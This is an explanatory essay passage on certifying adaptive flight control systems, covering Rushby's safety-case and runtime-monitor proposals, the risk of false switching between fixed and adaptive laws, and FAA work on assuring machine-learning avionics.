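In *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, proposes that certifiers should require applicants to explicitly state their safety claims and the argument for them. Standards such as DO-178B usually specify only the evidence, leaving the reader to infer what it is meant to establish.

Rushby criticises DO-178B for checking correctness, meaning that the code matches its specification exactly. That suits a fixed law, but an adaptive law's specification is deliberately incomplete because the law will learn some of its behaviour in flight. Rushby would have engineers extend the safety analysis into the software and identify which hazards the learning could create, without requiring them to define one correct set of weights.

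Parts of the argument can take the form of a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ C

This means that the claim C follows from the design S and the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. A computer can check the reasoning, and the proof passes only if the engineer has stated every assumption it needs. People still have to judge whether the assumptions are plausible.

A monitor can also check the assumptions during flight. Rushby (2008), in *Certifying for the Unexpected*, suggested that if adaptive systems move part of the design into operation, part of the assurance should move there too. The system could switch from the fixed law to the adaptive one when an assumption is violated. But some assumptions are hard to check. On the roll plant, the fixed law might assume that *a* stays below +1, and no sensor measures *a*. The monitor would have to estimate it from the aircraft's motion, and much the same task makes the adaptive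 law hard to certify.

Switching by mistake is itself dangerous. In 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second during a violent upset. An automatic check rejected the correct measurement as implausible and reset the flight displays, so the pilots lost their instruments while they were trying to recover.

In the talk on the paper, Rushby (2009) put the risk from unwanted switches at no more than

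(1 − f) × c × P

where f is the fraction of flights that need the adaptive law, c is the cost of using it when nobody needs it, and P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect. Because f is tiny, nearly every flight is an opportunity for a false alarm. Suppose one flight in 10 million needs the adaptive law, and one unwanted switch in ten destroys the aircraft. If unwanted switches happen more often than once in a million flights, the mechanism will destroy more aircraft than it could ever save.

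Rushby was more pessimistic in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, which seems to be a later set of slides. He believed an automatic switchover after damage was "impossible to certify" and that pilots would never use a manual one. Any certification has to assume something about the damage, and he thought it almost impossible to write a useful assumption because any part of a surface may break, and the broken piece may come off cleanly or keep flapping.

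An aircraft may need as many as 30 sets of scheduled gains, and engineers have to certify each set and the transitions between them. He would prefer to replace the schedule with a few crude fixed laws and an adaptive law. The fixed laws would act as the backup in a run-time assurance scheme, and the adaptive law would improve performance inside the limits they protect. The fixed laws would need only to be safe, so they should cost less to develop than a full schedule.

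### Where the studies disagree

The example controller in the FAA study depends on the kind of switch that Rushby came to reject. Wilkinson and colleagues treated the decision to engage as another requirement to specify and verify. That is reasonable for a failure that sensors can identify, such as a jammed actuator. Rushby's objection is much stronger for structural damage, because nobody can list its forms in advance.

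Jacklin saw some promise in letting the pilot decide whether to activate an adaptive control law. He thought regulators might place a pilot-activated law in a less demanding safety category, and pointed to a Garmin autopilot on Cirrus aircraft with a button that levels the wings from up to 75 degrees of bank. That system is a certified pilot aid, but it does not adapt. Pilots also know roughly what the button will do, which is harder to guarantee for a law that learns after damage.

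Jacklin leaned towards simulation, while Wilkinson and colleagues and Rushby wanted more formal analysis. They would probably agree on a combination of the two, since Jacklin also wanted better stability analysis and the FAA study kept Monte Carlo simulation among its methods. Rushby warned that a large safety case can look convincing and still contain a flaw. If the flaw is a wrong assumption, even a perfectly built monitor will check for the wrong thing.

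### From adaptive control to machine learning

Jacklin knew of no FAA-certified adaptive flight control law in 2008, and in 2024 the researchers who flew an adaptive law on the Cessna Citation still knew of none that the FAA had certified.

The FAA has since published a roadmap for AI safety assurance, which distinguishes learned systems, whose training ends before use, from learning systems, which continue to change during use. TaxiNet with frozen weights would be a learned system, while an MRAC law would be a learning system if the FAA counts it as AI.

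Even frozen networks fit the existing process badly. An FAA research plan says that current practices have no assurance requirements for learning from data and rely on detailed requirements tracing and repeatable tests, which many AI technologies cannot provide. The trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, in *AI and ML add complexity to military avionics safety certification*, reports that commercial aircraft may not use AI whose decisions change in real time. This is a journalist's summary, not the text of a rule, but it is consistent with the absence of certified examples.

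An industry presentation published by the FAA (2021) raises the question of whether learning in service could count in favour of a product that falls short of the standard when new but soon exceeds it. It also raises the question of whether a built-in monitor would be an adequate safeguard. The first idea is difficult to apply to a flight control law, because the aircraft must stay within its limits while the law is still learning.

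More recent work has moved towards other functions. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer give two examples of what the aviation industry now wants from machine learning: seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path. Paul, Prince and colleagues at GE developed an assurance method for the FAA, based on "overarching properties", in which an applicant argues that a system has a few general properties instead of following a long list of process steps. The method is similar to Rushby's safety case, but they developed it for a system that helps an aircraft line up with a runway.
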